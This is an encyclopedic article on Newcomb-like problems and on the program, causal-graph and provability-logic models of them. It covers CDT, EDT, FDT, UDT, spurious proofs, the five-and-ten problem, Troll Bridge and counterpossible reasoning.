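# Newcomb-like problems that program, graph and provability-logic models do not capture

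## How programs, graphs and provability logic represent Newcomb's problem

Newcomb-like problems are decision problems in which someone's prediction of a choice helps to determine what that choice is worth. They are named after the physicist William Newcomb, who devised the original puzzle, which the philosopher Robert Nozick discussed in print in 1969. Philosophers have long used such puzzles to test rival theories of rational choice. From about 2009, a smaller group of mathematicians and programmers, many of them writing on the online forum LessWrong, treated the chooser as a computer program whose source code the predictor has read, and asked what program the programmer should have written.

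Researchers have described Newcomb-like problems as computer programs, as causal graphs with extra nodes for logical facts, and as formulas of provability logic, the logic of what a formal theory can prove. These descriptions agree on the standard problems and give the answers their inventors wanted. They fail, or give answers that few people like, when the uncertain event is a mathematical fact, when the agent can compute what its predictor does, and when several agents each choose a policy in advance.

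### Two boxes and two theories

An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only box B ("one-boxing"). A predictor with a long record of correct forecasts, called Omega in many sources, has already forecast the agent's choice and left. Before leaving, it put the million in box B if it expected one-boxing and nothing otherwise.

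| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) compares what each act would cause. Neither act can change what is in box B, so the probability p that box B is full is the same for both. Taking only box B is worth p × $1,000,000 on average, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is, so the CDT agent takes both.

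A follower of evidential decision theory (EDT) judges each act by how good the news of it would be. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) works through a version in which the predictor is right 99% of the time. If the agent one-boxes, box B is 99% likely to be full, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If the agent two-boxes, box B is 1% likely to be full, so two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. The EDT agent therefore takes only box B.

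A competent predictor can follow both lines of reasoning, so EDT agents usually leave rich and CDT agents usually leave with $1,000. Defenders of CDT answer that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality, and that meeting such a predictor doesn't make an agent less rational. They can also point to cases where EDT does worse. In the smoking lesion problem, an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. An EDT agent avoids smoking because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. It gives up a pleasure worth $1,000 without changing its chance of cancer.

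EDT also has a technical problem with agents that are deterministic programs. Such an agent, if it knows itself well, gives probability zero to any action it will not take, and probabilities conditional on an event of probability zero are undefined. One can add a little artificial uncertainty about the action, but Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, show why this works poorly. If an agent will take the best action only when cosmic rays strike its circuits, then conditional on taking that action, it has good reason to think it is damaged and to pay for a repair. The best action therefore looks bad for a reason unrelated to its merits.

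### A program that calls the agent twice

Vladimir Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, removed all the uncertainty from the problem. His world is a deterministic program, and the agent is a subprogram inside it that can read the source code of both. Such a world program computes the payoff and calls the agent's program wherever someone runs the agent or predicts it. Newcomb's problem comes out roughly like this, with 1 for one-boxing and 2 for two-boxing:

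```
def world():
    box_b = 1000000 if agent() == 1 else 0   # the prediction
    if agent() == 1:                         # the choice itself
        return box_b
    return box_b + 1000
```

The agent searches for machine-checkable proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form "agent() = a implies world() = u". It then returns the a that goes with the largest u it found. Two such statements have very short proofs. If agent() = 1, both calls return 1, box B holds the million, and the world program returns 1,000,000. If agent() = 2, box B is empty and the program returns 1,000. Neither proof requires the agent to know its own code. Since 1,000,000 is larger, the agent one-boxes. A payoff of $1,001,000 never comes up, because the same function would have to return 1 on one line and 2 on another.

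One of those two statements has a false premise, since the agent returns only one value, and in logic a false premise implies anything. The agent might therefore seem able to prove that two-boxing yields ten million. A reader's comment under Slepnev's post argues that it cannot. Suppose the search found a second value for the action the agent does not take. That action would then imply two incompatible payoffs, which is a contradiction, and so would imply every payoff, including one larger than anything on offer. The agent would have taken the action to get that payoff, which contradicts the assumption that it did not. So if the proof system is consistent, the agent finds one value for each action, and the value for the action it takes is the true one. The argument requires the correct statements to have short proofs, as they do here. Where they do not, the agent can choose wrongly because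 of a spurious proof, which is valid but rests only on the fact that the agent does not take the action.

Slepnev's world() takes no input, so trying to influence its output can seem pointless. Vladimir Nesov's *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010) discusses how the code of such a program already determines its output, even though the agent's task is to make that output as large as possible. The agent infers by proof how the payoff depends on its choice, so this dependence need not be visible in the code. If the predictor used a differently written copy of the agent, and the agent could prove that the copy returns the same value as itself, the agent would decide in the same way.

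### One node for the algorithm

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the predictor errs one time in a hundred. Graphs can represent this more easily than proofs, because a proof either establishes a statement or doesn't. In a causal graph for Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the agent's predisposition to the act and to the prediction, and from the prediction to the contents of box B. The act and the contents of the box both have arrows to the payoff. A CDT agent evaluates an act with an operation called *do*, which sets the act to some value, cuts the arrows that lead into it and recomputes only what is downstream. Box B is not downstream of the act, so its contents do not change.

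Functional decision theory (FDT), the theory that Yudkowsky and Soares propose, keeps the operation and moves the place where the agent performs it. The agent treats its choice as the output of a fixed mathematical function, and the graph has a node for that output. An arrow runs from this node to the act, and another to the prediction. Write P for the agent's probabilities, G for the graph, x for what the agent has observed and V for the payoff. The three theories then choose the action a that maximises, respectively:

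- EDT: E[V | observation = x, act = a]
- CDT: E[V | do(act = a), observation = x]
- FDT: E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

The last line refers to itself, but this is harmless because an agent can have a variable for the output of its own procedure without yet knowing the value. When an FDT agent sets the node for this output to one-boxing, the prediction changes along with the act, and the expected payoff is $990,000. Setting the node to two-boxing gives an expected payoff of $11,000, so the agent one-boxes.

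These numbers match the EDT agent's, but the FDT agent computes them differently, as the smoking lesion shows. No arrow runs from the agent's algorithm to the lesion, because the lesion does not depend on any model of how the agent decides, so the FDT agent smokes. Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation between the agent and its predictor "subjunctive dependence" and illustrate it with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work, both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither influences the other.

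The same graph fits a prisoner's dilemma between two identical agents. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. A CDT agent holds the twin's chance of cooperating fixed at p, so it expects 2p from cooperating and 2p + 1 from defecting, and it defects. An agent that sets the shared node expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates.

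The description of Newcomb's problem includes the graph's arrow from the algorithm to the prediction, but nobody has a procedure for finding such arrows in an arbitrary world described down to its molecules. Soares and Fallenstein ask how an agent would recognise its own algorithm in an opponent whose programmer used another language or obfuscated the code, and what it should do about an opponent that copies it 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. Yudkowsky and Soares consider finding the arrows perhaps the largest open problem for their theory, and they avoid it by taking the graph as an input.

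The output of a fixed function is a matter of logic, so one of the two settings of the node describes something logically impossible, such as 6288 + 1048 not equalling 7336. A conditional whose "if" part is logically impossible is called a counterpossible, and there is no agreed account of how to reason with counterpossibles. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who regards some of FDT's recommendations as insane, including cooperation with a twin, also doubts that the theory needed to rely on counterpossibles. He suggests that the agent could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who one-boxes in this problem, which is a contingent proposition because such agents are possible. This would remove the impossibility, but the graph would still have to specify what else in the world changes under the supposition.

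### Formulas about what can be proved

Provability logic is a modal logic, meaning a logic with an added operator, written □. The formula □φ means that a given formal theory proves φ. In this literature the theory is usually Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* traces the subject to Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931 and Löb's theorem of 1953.

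Löb's theorem states that if PA proves that φ is true if provable (PA ⊢ □φ → φ), then PA proves φ (PA ⊢ φ). The version inside the modal logic is □(□φ → φ) → □φ. PA therefore proves that provability implies truth only for statements that it proves anyway. When φ is a contradiction, written ⊥, the theorem yields Gödel's result that a consistent PA does not prove its own consistency.

Löb's theorem can also settle statements whose truth seems undetermined. The post *fixed point theorem in the finite and infinite case* gives the example of an infinite sequence of statements, each of which holds exactly if the next one is provable. If the whole sequence were provable, each next statement would be provable, so every statement would hold. PA can prove this implication, which is □φ → φ with φ standing for the whole sequence, so by Löb's theorem every statement in the sequence is true.

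An agent in this setting is a formula, or a list of formulas, that specifies its action. The formulas for the predictor and the payoff may refer to the agent's action directly, much as a world program may call the agent. The agent's formulas may refer to the world only inside a □, because if the agent ran the world, which in turn runs the agent, it would never finish. Under this restriction, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that the agent's choice exists and is unique up to provable equivalence.

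The choice rule comes from updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. In UDT an agent chooses a policy, a map from observations to actions, by the logical consequences of its own algorithm producing that policy. Soares and Fallenstein give a proof-based version. Its inputs are the source code of an environment E(), which computes an outcome, and of an agent A(), which computes a policy. It also has a finite list of outcomes, sorted from best to worst, and a finite set of policies. The procedure is short:

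1. Take the best outcome o on the list.
2. Go through the policies in order. For each policy π, ask whether PA proves "A() = π implies E() = o".
3. At the first such proof, stop and return π.
4. If no policy has one, move to the next-best outcome and repeat.
5. If the list runs out, return the first policy in alphabetical order.

In a UDT agent, A() is this procedure applied to the environment and to its own source code. Standard self-reference techniques make this possible.

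To write Newcomb's problem as formulas, let A mean "the agent takes only box B" and P mean "the predictor fills box B". If the predictor runs the agent's program, then P ↔ A. The outcomes, from best to worst, are P ∧ ¬A ($1,001,000), P ∧ A ($1,000,000), ¬P ∧ ¬A ($1,000) and ¬P ∧ A ($0). Suppose the agent considers two-boxing before one-boxing for each outcome.

For $1,001,000 it first asks whether □(¬A → (P ∧ ¬A)) holds. Since P and A are equivalent, P ∧ ¬A is a contradiction, and the question shrinks to □A: does PA prove that the agent one-boxes? If so, the agent two-boxes. Otherwise it asks the matching question about one-boxing, which shrinks to □¬A, and one-boxes if the answer is yes. If neither proof exists, it turns to $1,000,000. The test for two-boxing is □(¬A → A), which is □A again and has already failed. The test for one-boxing is □(A → A), which always succeeds. So the agent one-boxes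 in every case except the first, and the whole procedure comes to

A ↔ ¬□A.

The agent takes only box B if and only if PA does not prove that it does. If PA did prove it, the agent would find the proof at its first test and two-box. PA could verify this too, and so would prove both A and ¬A. So if PA is consistent, no such proof exists and the agent one-boxes for $1,000,000. The formula A is equivalent to ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove because of Löb's theorem. If the agent tries one-boxing first, the formula is longer but the choice is the same.

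This tidy formulation requires the agent to have a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can determine whether any given program ever stops. The agent needs it because no ordinary search can establish that a proof does not exist. Slepnev had already replaced a limit on proof length with such an oracle in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). Soares and Fallenstein accept this requirement because their aim is to define the best policy, and they don't intend the definition to be run. They are less comfortable with environments that involve chance, where there may be no proof that a policy leads to a particular outcome. If the environment program returns an expected value, a proof can link a policy to that number instead.

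### Choosing before the coin falls

In Newcomb's problem the agent sees nothing relevant before it chooses, so a policy is just an action. The two differ when the predictor acts first and the agent sees the result. In Soares and Fallenstein's example, a blackmailer who has the agent's source code can release a computer virus that will cost the agent $150 million unless it pays $100 million. He releases it only if he is confident that the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, paying costs less than refusing, so a CDT agent pays. Soares and Fallenstein's algorithm has the outcomes 0, −100 and −150, in millions of dollars, and the policies Pay and Refuse. It starts with 0 and looks for a policy that provably leads to it. There is no such proof for Pay, because an agent that pays gets blackmailed. The algorithm returns Refuse, since an agent that refuses is provably never blackmailed and so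 loses nothing.

Such an agent is updateless, meaning that it picks the policy that looks best before any observation and then follows it. Soares and Fallenstein argue that choosing policies can only help. The agent can always pick the policy that reacts to each observation as an ordinary agent would, but an ordinary agent cannot always imitate one that chooses policies.

Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* tests that claim more sharply. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, provided it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and the agent must decide whether to pay.

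Seen from that moment, paying costs $100 and brings nothing, and both CDT and EDT agents refuse. Seen from before the toss, the policy of paying is worth 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950, and the policy of refusing is worth $0. As a world program:

```
def world():
    pays = (agent("tails") == "pay")
    if_heads = 10000 if pays else 0
    if_tails = -100 if pays else 0
    return 0.5 * if_heads + 0.5 * if_tails
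```

One short proof shows that agent("tails") = "pay" implies world() = 4950, and another shows that refusing implies world() = 0, so the agent pays. The FDT equation also leads the agent to pay. When an FDT agent sees tails, it sets the node for its procedure's output on the input "tails", but it does not condition its probabilities on tails. The predictor's payment on heads also depends on that node.

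The obvious objection to paying the $100 is that the agent already knows how the coin fell. The payment benefits a version of the agent that does not exist, or at least is not here. In Newcomb's problem, the agent that leaves $1,000 behind usually gets the million itself. Hardly anyone disputes that an agent able to commit to paying before the toss should do so, but people disagree about whether an agent that never had that chance should pay.

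The updateless answer, which is to pay, looks better in a symmetric variant. However the coin lands, the predictor asks for $100, then pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way. The updateless agent ends with $9,900 either way, while an agent that considers only the actual outcome refuses and ends with nothing. Ignoring the other outcome can therefore cost an agent money in the actual one. This does not show that an agent should pay in the original case, where paying after tails only loses money.

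The stronger argument for paying applies to agents that can rewrite themselves. Before the toss, an agent that would refuse to pay on tails would want to replace its decision procedure with one that pays, so it is not reflectively consistent. An updateless agent would keep its procedure because it already pays on tails.

### What the models take for granted

In the program for counterfactual mugging, the only uncertainty is in the two factors of 0.5, which the modeller supplied. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) explicitly describes the setting of Slepnev's model as a deterministic universe that the agent knows, with a single action and a halting oracle. Mathematical facts are fixed in that setting, and the agent can learn any provable one from the oracle. If the predictor consulted a distant digit of pi instead of a coin, the program would calculate the digit and get one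 definite result, so there would be no place for a 0.5. The graphs of Yudkowsky and Soares do allow a probability for the value of a sum such as 6288 + 1048, but their equation takes such probabilities as given, with no rule for setting them or for revising them after further computation.

All the models also require the agent to reason sensibly about what would happen if it took an action it will not take. In the program and the formulas, this works because the predictor's dependence on the agent is easy to prove and the agent cannot prove its own choice beforehand. In the graph, it works because a person who understood the problem drew the arrows.

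The program model does not represent computing power. In the slides of *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals*, Slepnev asks for the correct decision, "never mind the reasoning cost". The predictor in the world program is only a call to agent(), which returns the right answer at once however long the agent thinks. The model cannot express that one party has ten times the other's computing time, or that the agent could work out the prediction before choosing.

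These models also optimise the policy of only one program, and they treat every other agent as part of a given environment. They can handle a twin, because a twin is a second call to the same function. But when two different programs each choose a policy based on what they expect from the other, there can be several stable outcomes, and a rule that maximises one agent's payoff in a given environment does not determine which to expect.

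## An agent that can prove what it will not do

### A program that always outputs Low

Proof-based UDT takes an environment and an agent as inputs. In Newcomb's problem the agent was the procedure itself, but the definition allows other agents. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein apply the procedure to a very simple agent, a program called const Low that always outputs Low. The environment pays 3 for the action High, 2 for Med and 1 for Low. If it makes sense to ask which action would be best for this program, the answer should be High.

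The procedure starts with the best outcome, 3. Suppose it tries Med first. PA can prove that const Low outputs Low, since the program is one line of code, and therefore that it does not output Med. The statement "if const Low outputs Med, the payoff is 3" then has a provably false premise, and a false premise implies anything, so PA proves the statement and the procedure returns Med. PA can prove in the same way that Med leads to 2, which is the sensible value, or to 1, or to a million. The procedure stops at 3 only because it tries 3 first.

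If the procedure tries High before Med, it returns High, which is the right answer. But it would have accepted High whatever reward the environment gave for it, because const Low does not output High either. Three of the six orders of the actions put Med ahead of High and so give the wrong answer. The procedure never returns Low, because const Low outputs Low and gets 1, and PA, if consistent, cannot prove otherwise. If there were a fourth action worth nothing and the procedure tried it first, the procedure would return that action.

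### Leaving ten dollars on the table

The failure in the one-line program can also affect a program that compares its options. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and gets whatever it takes. It spends a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5, the payoff is x, and if I take the $10, the payoff is y", where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with x larger than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

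Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, the payoff is 5, and if it takes the $10, the payoff is 0". The argument is as follows.

1. Suppose PA proves P.
2. The agent, given enough time, finds the proof. Since 5 is larger than 0, it takes the $5.
3. The first half of P is then true, because the payoff is 5. The second half is also true, because the agent does not take the $10.
4. So if P is provable, P is true, and PA can carry out this reasoning itself.
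5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.

The agent therefore finds the proof and takes the $5. Thinking longer does not help, because the proof, though spurious, contains no mistake. Demski and Garrabrant concede that they cheated slightly by treating the two bills differently, since the agent takes the $5 when it finds a proof and the $10 by default.

*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen 2014) studies agents that treat their actions more evenly. For each action, the agent goes through a fixed list of possible payoffs and uses a halting oracle to find the first one that PA proves the action leads to. It stores that payoff, then takes the action with the highest stored payoff. Suppose the list for the $5 bill begins with 5, and the list for the $10 bill begins with 0. If PA proved that the agent does not take the $10, it would also prove that taking the $10 leads to 0. The agent would then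 store 0 for the $10 and 5 for the $5, and take the $5. A proof that the agent does not take the $10 would therefore make it not take the $10, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

This argument works only because PA can establish the order in which the agent searches. If the order were unknown, we could not infer from the existence of a proof that the agent finds it before the sensible one. Benson-Tilsen concludes that this kind of self-knowledge is dangerous for an agent that decides by searching for proofs.

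### Doing whatever one can prove one won't do

Vladimir Nesov found a remedy, which Slepnev made the first step of the agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. Before considering payoffs, the agent checks, for each action, whether PA proves that it will not take that action. If it finds such an action, it takes it immediately. This rule is nicknamed "playing chicken with the universe", though a plainer name would be the self-contradiction rule.

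If PA proves only true statements, the agent never has to act on this rule. If PA proved that the agent won't take some action, the agent would take it, and PA would have proved something false. So no such proof exists, and the agent can't derive a spurious payoff from one.

Proof-based UDT does not need a separate rule when it evaluates itself, because its search begins with the best outcome. If PA proved that UDT does not return some action a, it would also prove that a leads to the best outcome on the list. UDT would then have to return either a, which is a contradiction, or another action that provably leads to the best outcome. So, as Soares and Fallenstein point out, either the agent gets the best outcome, or PA cannot rule out any action and every proof the agent finds is genuine.

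For agents of the kind that Benson-Tilsen studies, a search order is safe only if the list for every action begins with the highest possible payoff. With 10 at the top of both lists, a proof that the agent leaves the $10 bill would make it store 10 for that bill, and it would then take an action that PA had ruled out. Suppose instead that some list begins lower. If another action is worth more than the lowest first entry, the agent will never take the action whose list begins with that entry, however much that action pays. The agent can't avoid this by choosing an order to suit the problem, because it would have to know the payoffs in advance.

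Even so, Benson-Tilsen finds the rule unappealing, because the agent seems to sabotage its self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its code would keep the rule. The rule is also hard to extend to agents that use probabilities. The obvious counterpart is to take any action that has probability zero, but in at least one formal framework this may only give such actions an infinitesimal probability, which leaves little basis for estimating their payoffs.

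The rule's main limitation is that it protects only an agent that contains it. The program const Low does not, so PA still proves that it doesn't output Med, and Med still implies every payoff. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether a rock with the word "Low" written on it is an agent, and how complex a program has to be before it makes sense to ask what would happen if it chose High. A theory of choice may only have to cover the chooser, since rocks have no options, but even then the conditionals depend on which formal theory is used to prove them. The one-boxing agent of the previous section one-boxes exactly if PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove but stronger theories can. In such a theory, "the agent two-boxes" is refutable and again implies everything. The rule keeps PA from proving what the agent will do, and PA's conditionals happen to be sensible as a result, but it does not explain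 what makes them sensible, so it gives no general account of "what would happen if".

### Troll Bridge

The Troll Bridge problem shows that an agent protected in this way can still reason badly. Sam Eisenstat worked out the mathematics, and the story came later. An agent wants to cross a river. Crossing by the bridge is worth 10, and a slower route through the water is worth 0. If the agent crosses the bridge for a dumb reason, a troll blows up the bridge with the agent on it, for a payoff of −10. In the simplest version, the troll does this if and only if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. Almost all mathematicians believe that PA is consistent, so the troll should be no danger.

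The agent crosses if PA proves that crossing leads to 10, and otherwise takes the slower route. This agent already follows the self-contradiction rule, because if PA proved that it does not cross, PA would also prove that crossing leads to 10, and the agent would cross. Let B be the statement "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10". The rest of the argument takes place inside PA.

1. Suppose that PA proves B, and that the agent crosses.
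2. The agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing leads to 10. PA then proves that crossing leads to both 10 and −10, and therefore that the agent does not cross.
3. PA can also check the successful search that made the agent cross, so it proves that the agent does cross.
4. PA is therefore inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.
5. This shows that if PA proves B, then B is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves B.

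PA has now proved that crossing ends in an explosion. If PA is consistent, it does not also prove that crossing leads to 10, so the agent takes the slower route. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives the argument without the troll. Its agent chooses between a safe action worth 5 and a risky one worth 10 or 0, and the argument uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem instead of Löb's theorem.

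That counterexample responded to a natural idea about spurious proofs. A reader's comment under *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* had suggested calling a conditional silly if the shortest way to prove it is to refute its "if" part or to prove its "then" part outright. A sensible conditional would have a shorter proof that connects the two parts. A reply warned that someone could set Löbian traps for this criterion by changing the formal system to make certain proofs longer. Troll Bridge is a problem for the criterion even without such changes, because the argument for B never assumes that the agent fails to cross.

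Avoiding the bridge is defensible in this version, because an agent that acts only on proofs cannot prove that PA is consistent, and so cannot prove that the bridge is safe. The agent's actual reason is harder to defend. It is certain that the bridge would explode if it crossed, as if stepping onto the bridge could make arithmetic inconsistent.

In a version with probabilities, the decision not to cross itself looks wrong. The agent gives probability zero to anything its logic refutes and probability one to anything it proves. It takes any action to which it gives probability zero, and otherwise picks the action with the highest expected payoff, conditional on taking it. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because crossing had probability zero. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing leads to −10. Crossing then has an expected payoff of −10, which is worse than the 0 for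 not crossing, so the agent would cross only if it gave crossing probability zero, and the troll would blow up the bridge. Löb's theorem again turns this argument into a proof that crossing leads to −10, so the agent does not cross.

An agent that weighed risks would cross if it thought PA very probably consistent and the explosion not too bad. This agent refuses even if it loses only a millionth of a unit in the explosion and gains 10 from a safe crossing, because it gives the explosion probability one if it crosses. So Troll Bridge counts against EDT as well as proof-based theories, since both evaluate an action by adding "I take this action" to what the agent knows and seeing what follows. The agent treats crossing as a sign that PA is inconsistent, much as an EDT agent in the smoking lesion problem treats smoking as a sign of a lesion.

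Learning from experience does not solve the problem either. Many learning agents occasionally try random actions, but the troll can be redefined to punish random crossings too. Logical induction, a 2016 algorithm, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by simulating a betting market. An agent that uses it may cross safely for many rounds, collecting 10 each time, but eventually it finds the Löbian proof and stops crossing.

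Some readers think the agent's reasoning is perfectly sane, because an agent of this design would cross only if its logic were inconsistent, and anyone who knew its source code and saw it step onto the bridge should expect an explosion. The counterargument is that an agent making a decision must answer a different question from an observer. A chess player may see a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate in four moves. It would be absurd for her to reject it on the grounds that only bad players sacrifice their queens and a bad player would bungle the next three moves. The move looks bad only because she has assumed that whoever makes it plays badly. The reasoning in Troll Bridge is circular in the same way, at least for the agent that uses probabilities, which has no independent reason to think that crossing is foolish.

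*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* draws the more radical conclusion that there may be no correct procedure for finding logical counterfactuals. It compares them to subjective probabilities, which can differ between two rational people as long as each person obeys a few coherence constraints, such as that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one. A wide range of counterfactual beliefs may be acceptable in the same way. If so, the Troll Bridge argument fails at the step from "the agent proves that crossing leads to something bad" to "the agent does not cross", because the agent's estimate of what would happen if it crossed is a separate belief that the proof does not determine.

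This gets the agent across the bridge, but it also lets the agent disregard a valid proof about its own action. A troll could also punish anyone who crosses despite such a proof. A defender can reply that this troll only punishes people for not reasoning as EDT does, and that one can invent a troll to punish any way of reasoning. The reply seems fair, but a large question remains open, because if coherence permits many counterfactual beliefs, two agents with the same information may disagree about whether to cross, and both may be rational.

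### Whether impossible suppositions imply everything

Philosophers have argued about such conditionals for decades, mostly without decision theory in mind. The standard accounts, by Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, evaluate counterfactuals by comparing possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. *Counterfactuals, Infinity and Paradox* states Lewis's 1973 condition, under which "if A were so, B would be so" is true if B holds at some world where A holds and at every other A-world at least as close to the actual world as that one. The conditional is also true if A holds at no possible world. An impossible A holds at none, so on this account every counterpossible is true.

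There are reasons not to simply reverse the clause. Timothy Williamson and others defend the result, and a short argument for it does not depend on the details of Lewis's account. "If A and B were both so, B would be so" looks undeniable. If A is impossible, then "A and B" is impossible too, whatever B is, so both hold at the same possible worlds, namely none. If conditionals whose parts hold at the same worlds have the same truth value, we can replace "A and B" with "A", and we get "if A were so, B would be so".

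Daniel Nolan and other philosophers reject the conclusion because some counterpossibles seem plainly false. Soares and Fallenstein give an example from computer science. Most researchers believe that P does not equal NP, which means roughly that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Much of the cryptography on the Internet depends on this. "If P equalled NP, that cryptography would fail" seems true, and would still seem true after a proof that P does not equal NP, while "If P equalled NP, that cryptography would be unbreakable" seems false. To account for this difference, Nolan and others add impossible worlds, where logical or mathematical falsehoods hold. The argument above then fails, because in some impossible worlds A holds and "A and B" does not.

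If every counterpossible is true, FDT has no basis for choosing. An FDT agent that will one-box considers what would happen if its decision function returned "two-box". Because this is impossible, it is true that the agent would get $1,000, that it would get $1,001,000, and that it would get any other sum. The procedure that was asked about const Low had the same problem, but its search order picked out an answer, and FDT has no search order to do that. A philosopher who accepts the standard view can say that this is a problem only for theories that use such suppositions. CDT does not need them if it treats the agent's physical act as a contingent event.

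Impossible worlds let a decision theorist count some conditionals with impossible antecedents as true and others as false. "If the function returned 'two-box', box B would be empty" can be true while "if the function returned 'two-box', box B would be full" is false. Which one is true depends on which impossible worlds are closest, and the general theory does not specify that. For example, if 6288 + 1048 were 7337 instead of 7336, then 6288 + 1049 might still be 7337, which keeps more of the actual sums, or it might be 7338, which keeps the rule that adding one more gives one more. The story in Newcomb's problem fixes the ordering, since everyone understands that the prediction goes along with the choice, but the story in Troll Bridge does not. Someone who thinks the agent should cross regards a world where it crosses and PA is consistent as closer than one where it crosses and PA is inconsistent.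 The semantics allows both this ordering and its reverse.

Demski and Garrabrant prefer the word "counterlogicals" for the suppositions that such agents need, and they note that the need for counterlogicals rules out most existing accounts of counterfactuals. It does not rule out accounts that use impossible worlds, but an agent cannot calculate with one of these until somebody supplies the ordering of worlds.

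### Suppositions about one's own output only

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that FDT's main drawback compared with CDT is the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossibles. They consider the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. FDT agents also only need to evaluate certain counterpossibles, such as how a predictor's forecast would change if the FDT algorithm had a different output. People do this fairly well, since they can often tell when someone is predicting them and think about how their choices bear on the prediction.

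The comparison with mathematicians works as long as the agent doesn't know what it will do. No one knows whether the twin prime conjecture is true, so mathematicians can reasonably suppose either that it is or that it isn't. If someone proved it, supposing it false would cause the same kind of trouble as const Low did. The restriction to one's own output does not remove the hard cases, because in both the five-and-ten problem and Troll Bridge, the agent asks only what would follow from its output and still goes wrong.

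Yudkowsky and Soares also consider a way to avoid impossible suppositions. The agent could ask what would happen if it used a different decision function, which is possible. But Newcomb's predictor examined the function the agent actually uses. To get the right answer, the agent would have to imagine that everyone who predicts its actual function forecasts the other function's choice instead. It would then be supposing that its actual function behaves differently than it does, which is the impossible supposition it was trying to avoid.

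Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, thinks the problem is more than a technical gap. His first worry is that when mathematicians suppose something impossible, such as that there is a largest prime, they accept whatever follows, including a contradiction, and then reject the supposition. If FDT's suppositions worked like that, two-boxing would lead to an empty box, a full box and a box containing a round square. The mathematicians who reason about twin primes are therefore less helpful to FDT than they appear, because their methods are designed to expose an impossibility, and FDT needs to limit what follows from one.

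Schwarz also doubts that an agent's beliefs would still obey the laws of probability when it supposes that its decision function has an output it does not in fact have. The agent presumably remains certain of elementary arithmetic, which entails that the function does not have that output. It would then be certain of some premises and also certain that one of their consequences is false. This matters because Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce to justify maximising expected utility, and according to Schwarz that theorem assumes that suppositions leave probabilities coherent.

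His most specific objection is about what an agent may hold fixed. If the agent supposes that FDT recommended a different act in one problem than it actually does, does FDT's recommendation in a second problem stay the same? If not, FDT could recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem. Limiting suppositions to one's own output does not answer the objection, because the output of a general decision procedure covers every problem that anyone might give it.

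Even within a single problem, the supposition can change events far removed from the agent's choice. In a case that Schwarz calls Procreation, a man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that children would make him miserable, but he would much rather be miserable than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against children, he would probably never have been born, so FDT recommends that he have children and be miserable. A CDT agent in his position would stay childless and live better. The effects of the supposition are fairly clear here, but the trouble is that they include his father's decision, made before he was born.

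## Counterfactual mugging on a digit of pi

In counterfactual mugging, an updateless agent pays $100 after a coin lands tails, because the predictor would have given $10,000 on heads to an agent that pays on tails. *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (Vladimir Nesov, 2009) replaces the coin with a mathematical fact. The predictor announces that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8 and, because 8 is even, asks for $100. If the digit had been odd, the predictor would have paid $10,000 to an agent that would pay $100 if it were even. The predictor did not pick the digit to make money, and would have run the game whatever the digit was.

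The digit is a logical coin, a mathematical fact used in place of a coin toss. Few people know the 10,000th digit of pi, so even odds seem right before the announcement, and the policy of paying is worth $4,950, as it was with the coin. Nesov leaned towards paying, though he had changed his mind more than once about what a human being should do. He challenged the intuition that a coin could have landed differently but a mathematical truth could not have been different. In a deterministic world the coin could not have landed differently either, and Nesov had already asked readers to assume a deterministic coin in a postscript to *Counterfactual Mugging*.

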